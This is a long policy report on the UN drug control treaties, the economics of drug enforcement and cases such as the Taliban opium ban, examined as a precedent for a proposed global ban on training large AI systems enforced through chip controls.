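# Global drug prohibition as a precedent for enforcing a ban on advanced computing

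## The drug treaties and the argument drawn from them

Global drug prohibition is the body of treaties and national laws under which almost every state forbids people to make, sell or hold certain drugs except for medicine and research. Its legal basis is three United Nations conventions, of 1961, 1971 and 1988, each of which has more than 180 member states. Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to cite the system as a precedent. Some people who fear advanced AI want governments to ban training the largest systems worldwide and to enforce the ban by controlling the specialised chips that training needs. Critics reply that the world has already tried to suppress a profitable good by treaty, and that drugs stayed on sale while police gained much wider powers. The strength of that reply depends partly on what the drug treaties require of states, which is less uniform than the word "prohibition"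 suggests.

### The three conventions

International drug control began by regulating a legal trade. Neil Boister's introductory note for the United Nations, *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, lists six treaties concluded between 1912 and 1936, most of them under the League of Nations. Makers and traders had to hold a government licence and keep records for inspectors. Exporters needed a certificate from the importing state that the drugs were for medicine or science, and each government estimated its needs in advance. Only the 1936 treaty dealt mainly with traffickers and their punishment. The system left the growing of coca and cannabis unregulated and opium farming nearly so. By the end of the League era the prevailing view was that it worked, but illicit traffic, which had risen late in the Second World War, rose again in the 1950s.

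The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) merged the older agreements and extended control to the farming of the source plants. It covers opium, coca and cannabis, the drugs that chemists derive from them (morphine, heroin, cocaine) and synthetic opioids such as methadone. The main duty, in Article 4, is to limit the production, trade, use and possession of these drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". Article 36 requires each state, subject to its constitutional limitations, to make it an offence to grow, manufacture, sell, buy or possess the drugs in breach of the convention, and serious offences must carry prison or a similar penalty. States had 15 years to phase out opium smoking and 25 to phase out coca chewing and cannabis use, periods that have long expired. The text was a compromise. The United States had started the project but wanted tighter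 limits on opium farming, and in late 1962, as Boister recounts, it cast the only vote against a UN resolution in favour of the finished convention.

The 1961 treaty did not cover amphetamines, barbiturates or hallucinogens such as LSD. The United Nations' *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) placed them under international control, with lighter rules for most of them. Boister attributes the lighter rules mainly to the bargaining power of states with large pharmaceutical industries, which had also blocked special limits on manufactured drugs ten years earlier.

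The third treaty (United Nations, 1988) deals with illicit traffic and hardly regulates medicine. The 106 states that negotiated it in Vienna agreed to criminalise trafficking at every stage from cultivation to finance, along with the laundering of the proceeds. Courts or other authorities must have the power to order the release of bank records, and a state may not refuse on the ground of bank secrecy. States must monitor trade in precursors, the chemicals from which traffickers make drugs. They must also cooperate against smuggling at sea, where one state's officers may board a ship registered in another state if that state allows it. In the preamble, the parties say they needed to reinforce the two earlier treaties because of a "rising trend" in illicit production, demand and traffic.

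Article 3(2) obliges each state to make it a criminal offence to possess, buy or cultivate drugs for personal consumption in breach of the earlier treaties, but makes this duty subject to the state's "constitutional principles and the basic concepts of its legal system". The core trafficking offences carry no such qualification. According to the United Nations' official commentary of 1998, the drafters left it out there deliberately, to allow states no loopholes. The commentary also broadly interprets nearly identical wording that qualifies other offences, such as conspiracy. Under that interpretation, a "basic concept" may rest on statute, court decisions or ingrained practice, and it can change over time. If Article 3(2) is read the same way, a state whose constitutional court protects private drug use need not punish it.

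Article 3(4) also lets states replace conviction with treatment or education in personal-use cases, the duties on extradition and confiscation apply only to trafficking, and no provision requires a state to criminalise consumption as such. The same treaties therefore bind countries that imprison drug users and countries that send them to a clinic. Each treaty also permits a state to adopt stricter measures than it requires, and sets no limit on how strict they can be. The commentary adds only that such measures must respect international law, particularly human rights law.

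### How a drug comes under control

The 1961 and 1971 treaties sort drugs into numbered lists, or schedules, and a drug's schedule determines which rules apply to it. The UN can add a drug without amending the treaty, which makes the ban easy to extend. Under the 1961 convention, a state or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the UN Secretary-General of a substance. WHO then considers whether the substance is liable to abuse and ill effects similar to those of drugs already on the lists, or can be converted into one of those drugs. If WHO finds that either is true, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs may add it.

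The 1971 test is longer. WHO must find either that the substance produces dependence and also stimulates or depresses the nervous system in ways that disturb perception, mood, thought or movement, or that it resembles a drug already listed. WHO must also find enough evidence that present or likely abuse of the substance amounts to a public health and social problem. The Commission must accept WHO's medical findings but may weigh economic, social and legal considerations before it votes. A listing needs a two-thirds majority.

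WHO (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission placed two nitazenes, which are potent synthetic opioids, under the 1961 treaty and a synthetic cannabinoid, MDMB-FUBINACA, under the 1971 treaty. Such decisions take effect sooner under the 1961 treaty. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) states that the nitazene decisions took effect on 29 May 2026, the day the Secretary-General informed governments. The cannabinoid decision took effect 180 days later, on 25 November. Authorities first reported that drug in 2015, eleven years before the Commission's decision, but detections stayed in single figures as late as 2023, so the gap is a poor measure of how quickly the Commission can act.

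The same session left the coca leaf on the same list as cocaine. WHO's expert committee had reviewed the leaf for the first time in over thirty years and found that chewing it or drinking it as tea does not appear to pose significant public health risks. The committee still advised against any change because the leaf can be turned into cocaine easily and profitably. The advocacy group WOLA explains that the Commission's 53 member states vote only when WHO proposes a change, so the advice stood without a vote. WOLA also objected that the committee's reasons were unrelated to the evidence in its own review. The objection is fair on health grounds but weaker on legal grounds, since the 1961 treaty names convertibility as a reason for control. A ban on computing would rest on similar reasoning, because a chip is harmless until someone uses it to train a dangerous system.

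### Who runs the system

*Commission on Narcotic Drugs*, a summary from the UN Economic and Social Council, describes the Commission as the UN's principal policymaking body on drugs. The Commission decides what the treaties cover, passes resolutions, and has set up an expert panel ahead of a general policy review in 2029. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) is closer to a civil service. It provides the Commission's secretariat, gathers reports of new drugs, publishes the yearly *World Drug Report* and trains national officials.

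The job of watching whether states comply falls to the International Narcotics Control Board. Its thirteen members serve as individual experts, and the Economic and Social Council elects them for five years at a time. The Board examines each state's yearly estimate of the narcotics it needs, and sets the figure itself if a state sends none. When a state seriously fails in its duties, Article 14 of the Single Convention lays out what the Board may do:

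- ask the government, in confidence, for consultations or an explanation;
- call on it to adopt remedial measures;
- bring the matter to the other parties, the Commission and the Council;
- recommend that other states stop drug exports to the country, imports from it, or both.

It may also publish its findings. It has no police and cannot compel anything, and it can study conditions inside a country only if the government agrees and chooses the means. Even the embargo would work poorly, since it would stop the licensed trade that supplies hospitals but not the smuggling.

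Drafts of the 1961 convention would have let the Board conduct local inquiries and impose a binding embargo, but Boister records that delegates dropped both powers to protect national sovereignty. They kept to the principle of indirect control, under which international bodies supervise governments and only governments deal with individuals. Any growth in police powers under drug prohibition therefore came mainly from national laws and budgets, within a treaty framework that permitted it.

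The Board does have information. Mishra (2026) reports in UN News that in March 2025 authorities used the Board's system of export notices to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough by the Board's estimate for 700 million to 1.6 billion doses. That estimate does not show how much fentanyl reached buyers that year, because makers who lose one shipment can look for another supplier.

### Licensed control and prohibition

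The drug treaties use two systems, prohibition and licensed control, and the 1971 convention contains both. Prohibition makes it a crime to make, sell or hold a good outside narrow exempted uses. Licensed control leaves the good legal but requires its makers, sellers and buyers to register, keep records and accept inspection, as with prescription stimulants.

| | Schedule I (for example LSD) | Schedules II to IV (for example amphetamine, diazepam) |
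|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Science and "very limited medical purposes", in institutions that the government controls or approves | Medicine and science, with a prescription for patients |
| Making and selling | Special licence or prior authorisation | Ordinary licence for firms and their premises |
| Possession | Special licence or prior authorisation | Legal authority "desirable", with no strict duty to require it |
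| Crossing borders | Only between government agencies or parties they specifically authorise, with a permit for each shipment | A permit for each shipment in Schedule II, an exporter's declaration in Schedule III, neither in Schedule IV |
| Inspection | Close supervision of all permitted activity | Regular inspection of makers, traders and institutions |

The licensed supply of narcotics also has a yearly limit. A country may not manufacture and import more in total than it consumes for medicine and science, converts into other products, exports, and adds to its stocks and special government reserves. The domestic amounts count only up to the country's estimates. A country that uses 100 kilograms of morphine on patients, exports 20 and adds 10 to its stock may therefore make and import a total of 130 kilograms. If it reaches 140 and still holds the extra 10 at the end of the year, the Board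 deducts them from the following year's allowance. Such a scheme can include even a field crop. Where a state allows opium farming, a government agency must choose the plots, license the farmers and buy the whole harvest within four months.

Under the drug treaties, the same drug can be legal or illegal depending on whether the holder is authorised to have it. Morphine, for example, is on the same schedule in a hospital as in a smuggler's suitcase. Licensing also relies on criminal law, since a licence means little if there is no penalty for trading without one. Boister likewise describes the Single Convention as mainly an outline of legal supply, which in turn defines what is illegal.

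The practical difference is how much of the demand can be met legally. Legal supply meets most of the demand for hospital painkillers in a rich country but almost none of the demand for cocaine, so cocaine buyers turn to the illicit market. Comparing computer chips to licensed medicines therefore assumes that most people who want chips could still get them legally, while comparing them to cocaine assumes that there would be many paying buyers with no legal source.

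Licensed control has failures of its own. INCB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) credits monitoring with preventing the diversion of controlled substances, but also notes persistent disparities in access to affordable pain relief. The Board is not a neutral judge of its own monitoring, so its admission about pain relief is stronger evidence than its claim about diversion.

### The "war on drugs"

The phrase "war on drugs" comes from American politics. In June 1971 President Richard Nixon called drug abuse "public enemy number one" and announced an offensive against it, and the language of war remained in use. Nixon's early programme spent much of its money on treatment, but the phrase later came to mean a harsher policy. From the 1980s this included long mandatory prison terms. Abroad, the United States gave money and equipment to police and armies that destroyed crops and fought traffickers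 in Latin America. Other governments have fought their own campaigns, including Mexico from 2006 and the Philippines from 2016. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), an account of the Commission's March session by a network of drug policy organisations, mentions a current US military campaign against "narcoterrorist" groups. Civil society speakers raised it in Vienna, while most government delegations avoided divisive subjects. These policies do not follow from the treaties alone, since many countries bound by them never declared a war on drugs.

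### The argument in five steps

In this report, a computing ban is a national or global rule that forbids AI training above a set size and restricts the chips and research that make such training possible. Training is the long computation developers use to build a system from data. The argument against such a ban, based on the record of drug prohibition, is as follows.

1. Drug prohibition failed to suppress supply. The amount that reached buyers did not lastingly fall, whatever the police seized.
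2. Governments responded to the failure with more enforcement, when they might have retreated.
3. That enforcement cost people liberties, including people who never used drugs.
4. A computing ban would share the causes of this outcome.
5. A computing ban would therefore go the same way.

The number of drug users gives some support to the claim about supply. Pajhwok's *Global drug use increase, synthetic drugs pose new threats* (2026), a news report on UNODC's latest survey, says that 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2 per cent of the world's population aged 15 to 64. That figure does not show how many people would have used drugs without the treaties, though. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) reports the Board's far more favourable view that the treaties have protected health worldwide and reduced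 the harm from illicit drugs. Both accounts could be right, because a ban may keep a market smaller than a legal one would be and still leave it large and growing.

The preamble to the 1988 convention offers some evidence that failure leads to stronger measures, since the parties cited growing traffic as their reason for adopting them. But it is weak evidence of cause, because politicians and police agencies have other motives for tough drug laws, such as elections and budgets, that would operate whether or not supply fell. The duty to open bank records shows how enforcement can also affect the liberties of people outside the drug trade. To trace traffickers' money, a state needs powers over banks, which hold everybody's accounts.

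The argument depends mostly on the claim that the two bans would share causes. A single precedent supports a prediction only if something identifiable produced the escalation in the drug case and would also be present in the computing case. If twenty comparable bans had all escalated, a forecaster could predict the same of the next one without knowing why, but one case does not establish a rate. The argument is unaffected by differences and similarities that played no part in causing the escalation, such as the fact that both regimes would rest on treaties. The precedent may also apply only in part, since a computing ban could share the causes that made financial surveillance grow but lack the ones that brought in soldiers.

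A critic could defeat the argument by showing that supply did fall, and stay down, for drugs that only a few factories could make, since advanced chips also come from very few factories. Another critic might accept the whole history but attribute the escalation to something peculiar to drugs, such as millions of individual users whose offences police could find only by searching homes and pockets. The licensed trade under the treaties offers a test, because the same Board and many of the same governments have overseen hospital morphine for sixty years. If that trade stayed under control without raids and soldiers, then treaty control of a dangerous good does not escalate by itself, and the remaining question is whether a computing ban would resemble the licensed drug trade or the prohibited one.

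The argument also attributes escalation to a ban's failure, so if controls on chips did prevent large training runs, the drug record would give little reason to expect escalation. Such a ban might still need intrusive inspection from its first day, but that is a separate objection. If advanced AI is far more dangerous than heroin, that might justify the harms of enforcement, but it does not show that they would be avoided, and it could make governments more willing to impose them.

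## Why enforcement has not suppressed the drug supply

Governments mostly publish how much of the drug supply they seize, not how much reaches buyers. Seizures can rise because officers catch a larger share of the trade or because the trade has grown. *Four takeaways from this year's World Drug Report* (2026), from Transform, a British group that campaigns for legal regulation, attributes rising seizures to expanding markets and calls them a measure of failure. Production estimates mostly support that reading, although one period fits it badly.

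### The world market in 2024

Illicit cocaine production reached an estimated 4,000 metric tons of pure drug in 2024, more than four times the level ten years earlier, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), a UN summary of the latest *World Drug Report*. Farmers planted more coca, and productivity also rose. Transform reports an increase from 1,000 tonnes in 2014 to over 4,000 in 2024.

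A rough calculation suggests that more cocaine is also getting through. ReliefWeb, a UN humanitarian information service, carried estimates that 3,708 tons were produced and 2,275 tons seized in 2023, which leaves 1,433 tons. The true remainder is probably larger, because the production estimate counts only pure cocaine, while the seizure figure includes the weight of whatever traffickers had mixed in. Even 1,433 tons is more than total production in 2014.

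Interdiction, the stopping of drugs in transit, may have held the market back for some years up to 2021, before production grew too fast for it to contain. According to ThePrint's summary, an earlier edition of the UN report found that seizures had grown faster than production and had contained total supply to some extent. The upper estimate of supply was higher in the mid-2000s than in 2021.

The rise in the number of users should be interpreted more cautiously. UNODC's total of 331 million for 2024 is 34 per cent higher than its figure for a decade earlier, but its research chief, Chloé Carpentier, said that better data and population growth explain part of the increase (CND Blog, *CND Chair’s Special Event to commemorate the International Day against Drug Abuse*, 2026). The share of people aged 15 to 64 who used drugs rose from 5.2 to 6.2 per cent (UN News, *Global drug use reaches record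 high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread*, 2026), an increase of about 19 per cent. Population growth explains most of the difference between the 34 and 19 per cent increases, and better data explain an unknown part of the 19 per cent. Most users (256 million) took cannabis, while 25 million took cocaine.

The range of drugs on sale has widened too. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, 118 of them for the first time. These drugs are outside international control and may be as dangerous as the controlled ones. Carpentier explained at the United Nations' *A special event on the presentation of the 2026 World Drug Report* (2026) that traffickers sell them to get round the law, but that their total harm has so far stayed limited because none has as many users as the controlled drugs. The figure of 755 therefore shows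 how quickly suppliers can evade a list of banned substances, but it is a poor measure of how much they sell.

### Enforcement as a tax on sellers

Economists who study drug markets treat enforcement much like a tax. In *Risks and Prices*, Reuter and Kleiman (1986) reasoned that dealers are in business to make money, so they pass the costs of enforcement on to users through higher prices. Those costs include lost drugs and cash, as well as extra pay for the risk of prison or of violence from other criminals.

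*How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) shows that sellers adjust to seizures by shipping more. If police seize one-third of all drugs, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for each kilogram that users consume. Users still get their kilogram, and they also pay for the half-kilogram that police seized.

How much they pay for it depends on where police took it. Caulkins and Reuter give a chain of cocaine prices from 2009, adjusted to full purity:

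| Stage | Price per pure kilogram | Share of retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Farm gate, Colombia | $800 | 0.7% |
| Export, Colombia | $2,400 | 2% |
| Wholesale by the kilogram, Los Angeles | $19,000 | 16% |
| Wholesale by the ounce, Los Angeles | $27,000 | 22% |
| Retail, United States | $122,000 | 100% |

If police in Colombia seize half a kilogram of cocaine for every kilogram that gets through, replacing the loss costs the trafficker $1,200 at the export price, about 1 per cent of what the surviving kilogram will sell for on American streets. Prices have changed since 2009, but the argument holds as long as cocaine is much cheaper at its source than at retail. Most cocaine is seized near its source, where it is cheap to replace. South America accounted for 64 per cent of the cocaine seized worldwide in 2024, Colombia's delegate said at the UN event, and Colombia alone seized a record 985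 tons in 2025.

Most of the markup comes at the bottom of the supply chain because each street dealer handles so little of the drug. Caulkins and Reuter illustrate this with invented but plausible numbers. A smuggler who moves 500 kilograms a year and wants $5 million for the risk adds $10,000 to the price per kilogram. A street dealer who sells half a kilogram a year and wants only $50,000 adds $100,000 per kilogram. In their breakdown of the retail price of cocaine in 1990, compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 per cent and compensation for physical danger 33 per cent.

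This account assumes that a dealer who pays $1,000 more for a kilogram charges about $1,000 more for it. Some economists think the increase is proportional instead, because many of a dealer's costs, such as theft by employees, depend on the value of the stock. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the American border and $500,000 at retail, and better interdiction raises the border price to $75,000. The retail price would rise to about $525,000 under the first assumption and to $750,000 under the second.

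Caulkins and Reuter regard the question as open. Cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted the proportional model well, but prices were falling for most of that time, and the fit could have arisen because the trade's growth cut costs at every level. They also report that the prices of coca leaf in Peru and opium in Afghanistan have swung widely with little visible effect on street prices in Los Angeles or London. Cocaine prices in the United States follow American heroin prices more closely than they follow European cocaine prices. Both findings suggest that conditions in the country of sale set the retail price, so seizures at the source probably have little effect on it.

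Governments could move enforcement to the street, where sellers add most of the price. According to Reuter and Kleiman, this is difficult for cocaine and marijuana because the markets are so large and few final sales happen in public. They thought enforcement had restricted heroin use much more effectively.

### What a higher price does to sales and revenue

Suppose that enforcement does raise the retail price. The effect on sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 per cent. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, express the effect on sellers' revenue as

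ΔR = (1 + ε)Δc

where ΔR is the percentage change in revenue, ε is the elasticity (a negative number) and Δc is the percentage change in the cost of supply, which equals the change in price when sellers compete.

Buyers in a hypothetical market spend $100 million a year, and enforcement raises the price by 20 per cent. With an elasticity of −0.5, they buy 10 per cent less and spend 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as much, so sellers' revenue rises by 8 per cent to $108 million. With an elasticity of −1.5, they buy 30 per cent less and spend 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times as much, so revenue falls by 16 per cent. The formula gives plus 10 and minus 10 per cent instead because it is an approximation for small changes.

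In a competitive market, the extra $8 million covers the higher cost of doing business under pressure from police, rather than adding to profit. Sellers must pay for replacement drugs, lookouts, bribes, and wages high enough to attract people to riskier work. Tougher enforcement therefore reduces drug use while drawing more resources into the drug trade. Sellers who escape arrest do earn more than before, because the price has risen to cover punishments that fell on others.

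Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for drugs centre on about −0.5, according to Becker and colleagues, but they vary widely, and reliable data on illegal sales are scarce. Buyers may also respond more to price changes over time. Caulkins and Reuter cite a study of opium in Taiwan between 1895 and 1945 that found an elasticity of −0.48 in the short run and −1.38 in the long run. If demand for modern drugs follows the same pattern, a crackdown that raises prices would increase the trade's revenue at first and reduce it later.

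Becker and colleagues also ask when such enforcement benefits society overall. Suppose the elasticity of demand is −0.5 and a gram sells for $100. Preventing the sale of one gram deprives a user of something they value at $100. It also raises suppliers' total spending by $100, even though they supply one gram less. Even without counting police spending, society therefore gains only if the gram would have done more than $200 of harm to other people.

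They conclude that a government could reduce consumption more cheaply by legalising a drug and taxing it heavily. A tax can raise the price as much as a ban does, and the treasury collects money that sellers would otherwise spend on evading the ban. The proof assumes that enough enforcement remains to make untaxed sales unprofitable. It also assumes that legalisation would not greatly increase demand, which they admit the evidence does not settle.

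### More prisoners and lower prices

The experience of the United States between 1985 and 2005 comes close to a test of the idea that enforcement raises drug prices as a tax would. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that a cocaine seller's risk of prison in 2005 was plausibly more than five times what it was in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much after adjusting for purity and inflation.

*The Temporal Relationship between Drug Supply Indicators* (Werb et al., 2013) collected long-run data from seven government monitoring systems. Between 1990 and 2007, American prices, adjusted for inflation and purity, fell by 81 per cent for heroin, 80 per cent for cocaine and 86 per cent for cannabis. Average purity rose by 60, 11 and 161 per cent respectively. In Europe, inflation-adjusted prices also fell over the same period, by 74 per cent for opiates and 51 per cent for cocaine. Seizures generally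 rose.

The estimated 80 per cent fall in American cocaine prices after 1990 is hard to reconcile with the price series used by Caulkins and Reuter. In that series, most of the decline came in the 1980s, prices changed little in the 1990s, and they fell by roughly another quarter from 2000 to 2007. Estimates of street prices depend heavily on how analysts adjust for purity and purchase size, so the direction of these trends is more trustworthy than their magnitude.

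Drug prices might have fallen further if fewer offenders had been imprisoned, so their fall does not prove that prison had no effect. The number of Americans in prison for drug offences grew fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000. In *An Empirical Analysis of Imprisoning Drug Offenders*, Kuziemko and Levitt (2004) compared cocaine prices across states and years in which the punishment of drug offenders grew at different rates. They estimated that harsher punishment had made cocaine 5 to 15 per cent more expensive. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, people used about 2.5 to 7.5 per cent less cocaine as a result. This supports the theory that enforcement works like a tax, but the effect was small for such a large increase in imprisonment.

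In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the available studies and found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises drug prices, even at the level of the trade that police target. They also warn that the studies are few and have serious methodological problems, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

Caulkins and Reuter explain the American paradox mainly by the state of the market in the 1980s. Cocaine was spreading quickly, dealing moved from nightclubs and circles of friends to open street corners, and smugglers developed new routes. In the first half of the decade the trade may have grown faster than the number of prisoners, which would have lowered each seller's risk. This growth cannot explain why prices stayed low after the market stopped growing, so they suggest that violence between dealers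 declined and demand weakened.

The numbers of chronic cocaine and heroin users in the United States each fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000, according to one official estimate. Less cocaine may therefore have reached American buyers. If enforcement had caused this by restricting supply, prices would have risen. They fell instead, which suggests that people wanted less cocaine, as heavy users from the 1980s grew older, quit or died.

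### Displacement

Enforcement often moves the drug trade to another place, which is possible because so many people can do the work at each stage. In the mid-2000s more than two million people in Afghanistan grew poppy or harvested opium. A true bottleneck would be a stage with so few operators that controlling them would control the whole supply. Smuggling needs fewer people than farming, but Caulkins and Reuter doubt that even smuggling is a bottleneck, because many competent criminals are ready to take it up.

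When drug production falls in one country, it can grow in another. Coca production fell in Peru from the mid-1990s and in Bolivia from the late 1990s, but Colombian farmers expanded and made up the difference. Similarly, Colombia quickly replaced Mexico as the main supplier of marijuana to the United States in the late 1970s, when Mexican fields were being sprayed with the weedkiller paraquat.

Colombia later sprayed its coca from the air under Plan Colombia, a security programme that the United States helped fund. In 2006, after Ecuador complained about drifting herbicide, Colombia promised not to spray within 10 kilometres of their shared border. *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* (Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo, 2017) used this limit to measure the effect of spraying, comparing coca growing just inside the strip with coca growing just outside it. Each additional hectare sprayed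 reduced cultivation by only 0.022 to 0.03 hectares, so the government had to spray 33 to 45 hectares to eliminate one hectare of coca. The study does not show how much of the failure came from farmers moving and how much from farmers replanting the same land.

*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) tracked how enforcement in Mexico displaced trafficking. Mayors from the National Action Party (PAN), President Felipe Calderón's party, were more likely to support the federal crackdown on traffickers. Dell compared towns where a PAN candidate narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost, so the two groups were otherwise similar. Dell then used a model of the road network to predict which detours traffickers would take to the American border if PAN towns became harder to cross. In the towns on those detours, the value of drugs seized rose by about 18.5 per cent. Drug-related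 killings rose in the PAN towns, and violence also spread along the new routes.

The same thing seems to have happened in Europe in 2024. Cocaine shipments shifted from big North Sea ports such as Antwerp and Rotterdam to smaller ones in France, Spain and Portugal, where Carpentier suggested they may be less likely to be intercepted. *Cocaine* (2026), from the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), still describes the supply as resilient.

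Displacement seldom fully offsets the effect of enforcement. A new route costs more than the old one, or traffickers would already have used it, so enforcement raises their costs even when they switch routes. And other regions cannot always make up a very large loss. Myanmar's yearly opium output has risen from 420 tonnes in 2021 to more than 1,000 since Afghanistan banned opium farming in 2022. But UN News reports that Myanmar, Laos and Mexico together have not replaced the more than 6,000 tonnes that Afghanistan produced in the year of the ban.

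### Substitution toward potency

Smugglers can also switch to stronger drugs. Border guards are more likely to find a large package than a small one, so the cost of smuggling depends on bulk, while customers pay for the drug's effect. If smuggling a kilogram of any drug costs $12,000, that adds $1.20 to each dose of a drug with 10,000 doses per kilogram, but only 2.4 cents to each dose of one fifty times as strong. Heavier enforcement raises the cost per kilogram, which widens this gap and favours the stronger drug.

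Synthetic opioids have this advantage in an extreme form. The three tons of fentanyl precursor that authorities stopped in March 2025 could have made at least 700 million doses. Synthetic drugs also need no farmland, so there are no crops to spray from the air or find by satellite. IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026) uses the latest UN figures to argue that synthetic drugs are set to replace plant-based ones because they are cheaper to make, easier to move and harder to intercept. IDPC notes that UNODC acknowledged in 2008 that suppliers replace a scarce drug with new and possibly more harmful ones.

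Some of the evidence for substitution is only suggestive. Caulkins and Reuter cite the drug policy scholar Mark Kleiman, who wondered whether American success in stopping marijuana, which is bulky and hard to conceal, had pushed smugglers into cocaine. In Europe, seizures of nitazenes, which are often stronger than fentanyl, have risen sharply as Afghan heroin becomes scarcer. Hundreds of people in Western and Central Europe have died from nitazenes. UNODC fears that these drugs will take over the heroin market but does not say they have.

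Enforcement is only one reason producers switch to synthetic drugs. A drug that costs less to make would attract them even if nobody were trying to stop them. The shift is also far from complete, since cannabis, cocaine and plant-based opiates together still have many more users than synthetic drugs. But by pushing producers to switch, a ban may make the remaining supply more dangerous, and it gives police a harder target than before.

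### How much use prohibition prevents

Even a growing illegal market may be smaller than a legal one would be. MacCoun and Reuter (2001) are critical of harsh enforcement, but they argue in *Drug War Heresies* that drug use would probably rise under legal commercial sale, because drugs would be cheaper and easier to get and companies could promote them. They add that nobody can predict the size of the increase well.

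Alcohol and tobacco use suggests how widely illegal drugs might be used if they were legal. More than two billion people drink and over a billion use tobacco, while 331 million use any illegal drug. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the law, since alcohol and tobacco were part of ordinary social life long before the drug treaties, and many people would avoid heroin even if a shop sold it. But the difference is so large that prohibition could be preventing hundreds of millions of people from using drugs even if it explains only a modest share of the difference.

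MacCoun and Reuter found more direct evidence in the Netherlands, which lets "coffee shops" sell small amounts of cannabis. Removing penalties for possession in the 1970s had little visible effect on use. As the shops multiplied and became more prominent, the share of Dutch 18-to-20-year-olds who had ever tried cannabis rose from 15 per cent in 1984 to 44 per cent in 1996. Use was also rising in other Western countries by the 1990s, so the shops cannot account for the whole increase, but the timing suggests that open commercial sale affects use more than the threat of punishment does.

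Drug prices support the same view. When Caulkins and Reuter wrote, a courier firm would have carried a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but smuggling a kilogram of cocaine added about $13,500 to its price. Drug dealers cannot advertise openly, use the courts to enforce a contract or build an efficient factory. These handicaps come from illegality itself, together with enough policing to make the ban credible. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that prohibition with a modest level of enforcement, about what the United States had in 1980, keeps prices far above what they would be in a legal market, and that spending beyond that level achieves very little more. They judge that the United States could have halved its drug prison population of 500,000 with only modest effects on drug use.

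Prohibition probably keeps the drug supply well below the level of a legal market, but decades of added enforcement have not produced a further lasting fall in most of the large markets. The first step of the argument against a computing ban therefore holds, but in a narrower form than its supporters usually claim. A government that wanted only to limit drug use could accept this result, but one that wanted to end it would find that each new measure achieved less than the last. Advocates of a computing ban are closer to the position of a government trying to end drug use if they believe that a single forbidden training run could be catastrophic.

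The timing of enforcement also matters. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that a drug market can settle at either a low or a high level of use. While few people sell a drug, buyers struggle to find it and police can concentrate on a handful of dealers. Once a mass market exists, buyers know several suppliers and police can give each dealer less attention. Enforcement may therefore have stopped some drugs from ever becoming popular, though this is hard to test because a market that never formed leaves little data. Caulkins and Reuter give some examples of enforcement keeping a market small, such as methamphetamine in New England, but none of enforcement permanently shrinking a mass market to a small one.

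## Cases in which a drug's supply did fall

Governments have occasionally cut the supply of a drug sharply. In Afghanistan, the Taliban shrank the world's largest opium crop by 95 per cent in one year. In the early 1980s, American officials ended the mass trade in the sedative methaqualone by persuading a handful of governments to cut off the supply of its powder. Similar campaigns against methamphetamine and fentanyl also reduced supply, but traffickers usually found new suppliers within months or a few years.

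### The Taliban's opium ban

The Taliban, who seized power in August 2021, banned poppy growing in April 2022, when Afghanistan produced about 80 per cent of the world's illicit opium. Their decree also banned making, carrying, trading or using narcotics. According to UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025), farmers had two months to harvest and sell the crop already in the ground, although the Taliban's counter-narcotics directorate denies that the decree allowed this. The ban's effect therefore first appears in the 2023 harvest.

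| Harvest | Poppy (hectares) | Opium (metric tons) | Farmers' income from opium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 | $1,360 million |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 | $113 million |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 | $260 million |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 | $134 million |
| 2026 | over 43,000 | just under 1,500 | about $525 million |

The 2026 figures come from UNODC's next survey. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) gives the area and tonnage, and Afghan Paper's Persian-language report *تولید تریاک در افغانستان پنج برابر بیشتر شده است* (2026) gives the income.

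The decree threatened growers with the destruction of their crop and punishment under Islamic law. In October 2023 the Taliban's Supreme Court set prison terms of six to twelve months for growing poppy and one to seven years for trafficking. The authorities reported destroying 16,000 hectares of poppy in 2024 and over 4,000 in 2025. UNODC could not verify the 2025 figure. Most of that destruction took place before its satellite images were taken, so its cultivation estimates exclude those fields.

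The ban's results varied with how firmly the Taliban controlled each province. In Helmand, in the south-west, poppy cultivation fell from 122,000 hectares in 2022 to 142 in 2023. In mountainous Badakhshan, in the north-east, farmers planted 6,639 hectares in 2025, up from 4,305 before the ban. When crews came to destroy fields between May and July 2025, farmers burned tractors and blocked roads. Reports suggest around a dozen civilians died in the clashes. The authorities suspended eradication for a time and cut off internet communications. Their counter-narcotics directorate later asked UNODC to leave the resistance out of its survey.

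Farmers bore most of the cost. Their opium income dropped by 92 per cent in the first year, and legal crops could not replace it. A hectare of poppy in Helmand brought in about $17,000 in 2025, compared with $1,600 for cotton and $800 for wheat. More than 40 per cent of farmland lay fallow that year, partly because of drought. Euronews' *Afghan farmers suffer heavy losses after Taliban ban opium poppy cultivation* (2025) reports that 85 per cent of families in northern provinces had been unable to replace their poppy income. About four million Afghans had also returned from neighbouring countries and were competing for scarce work.

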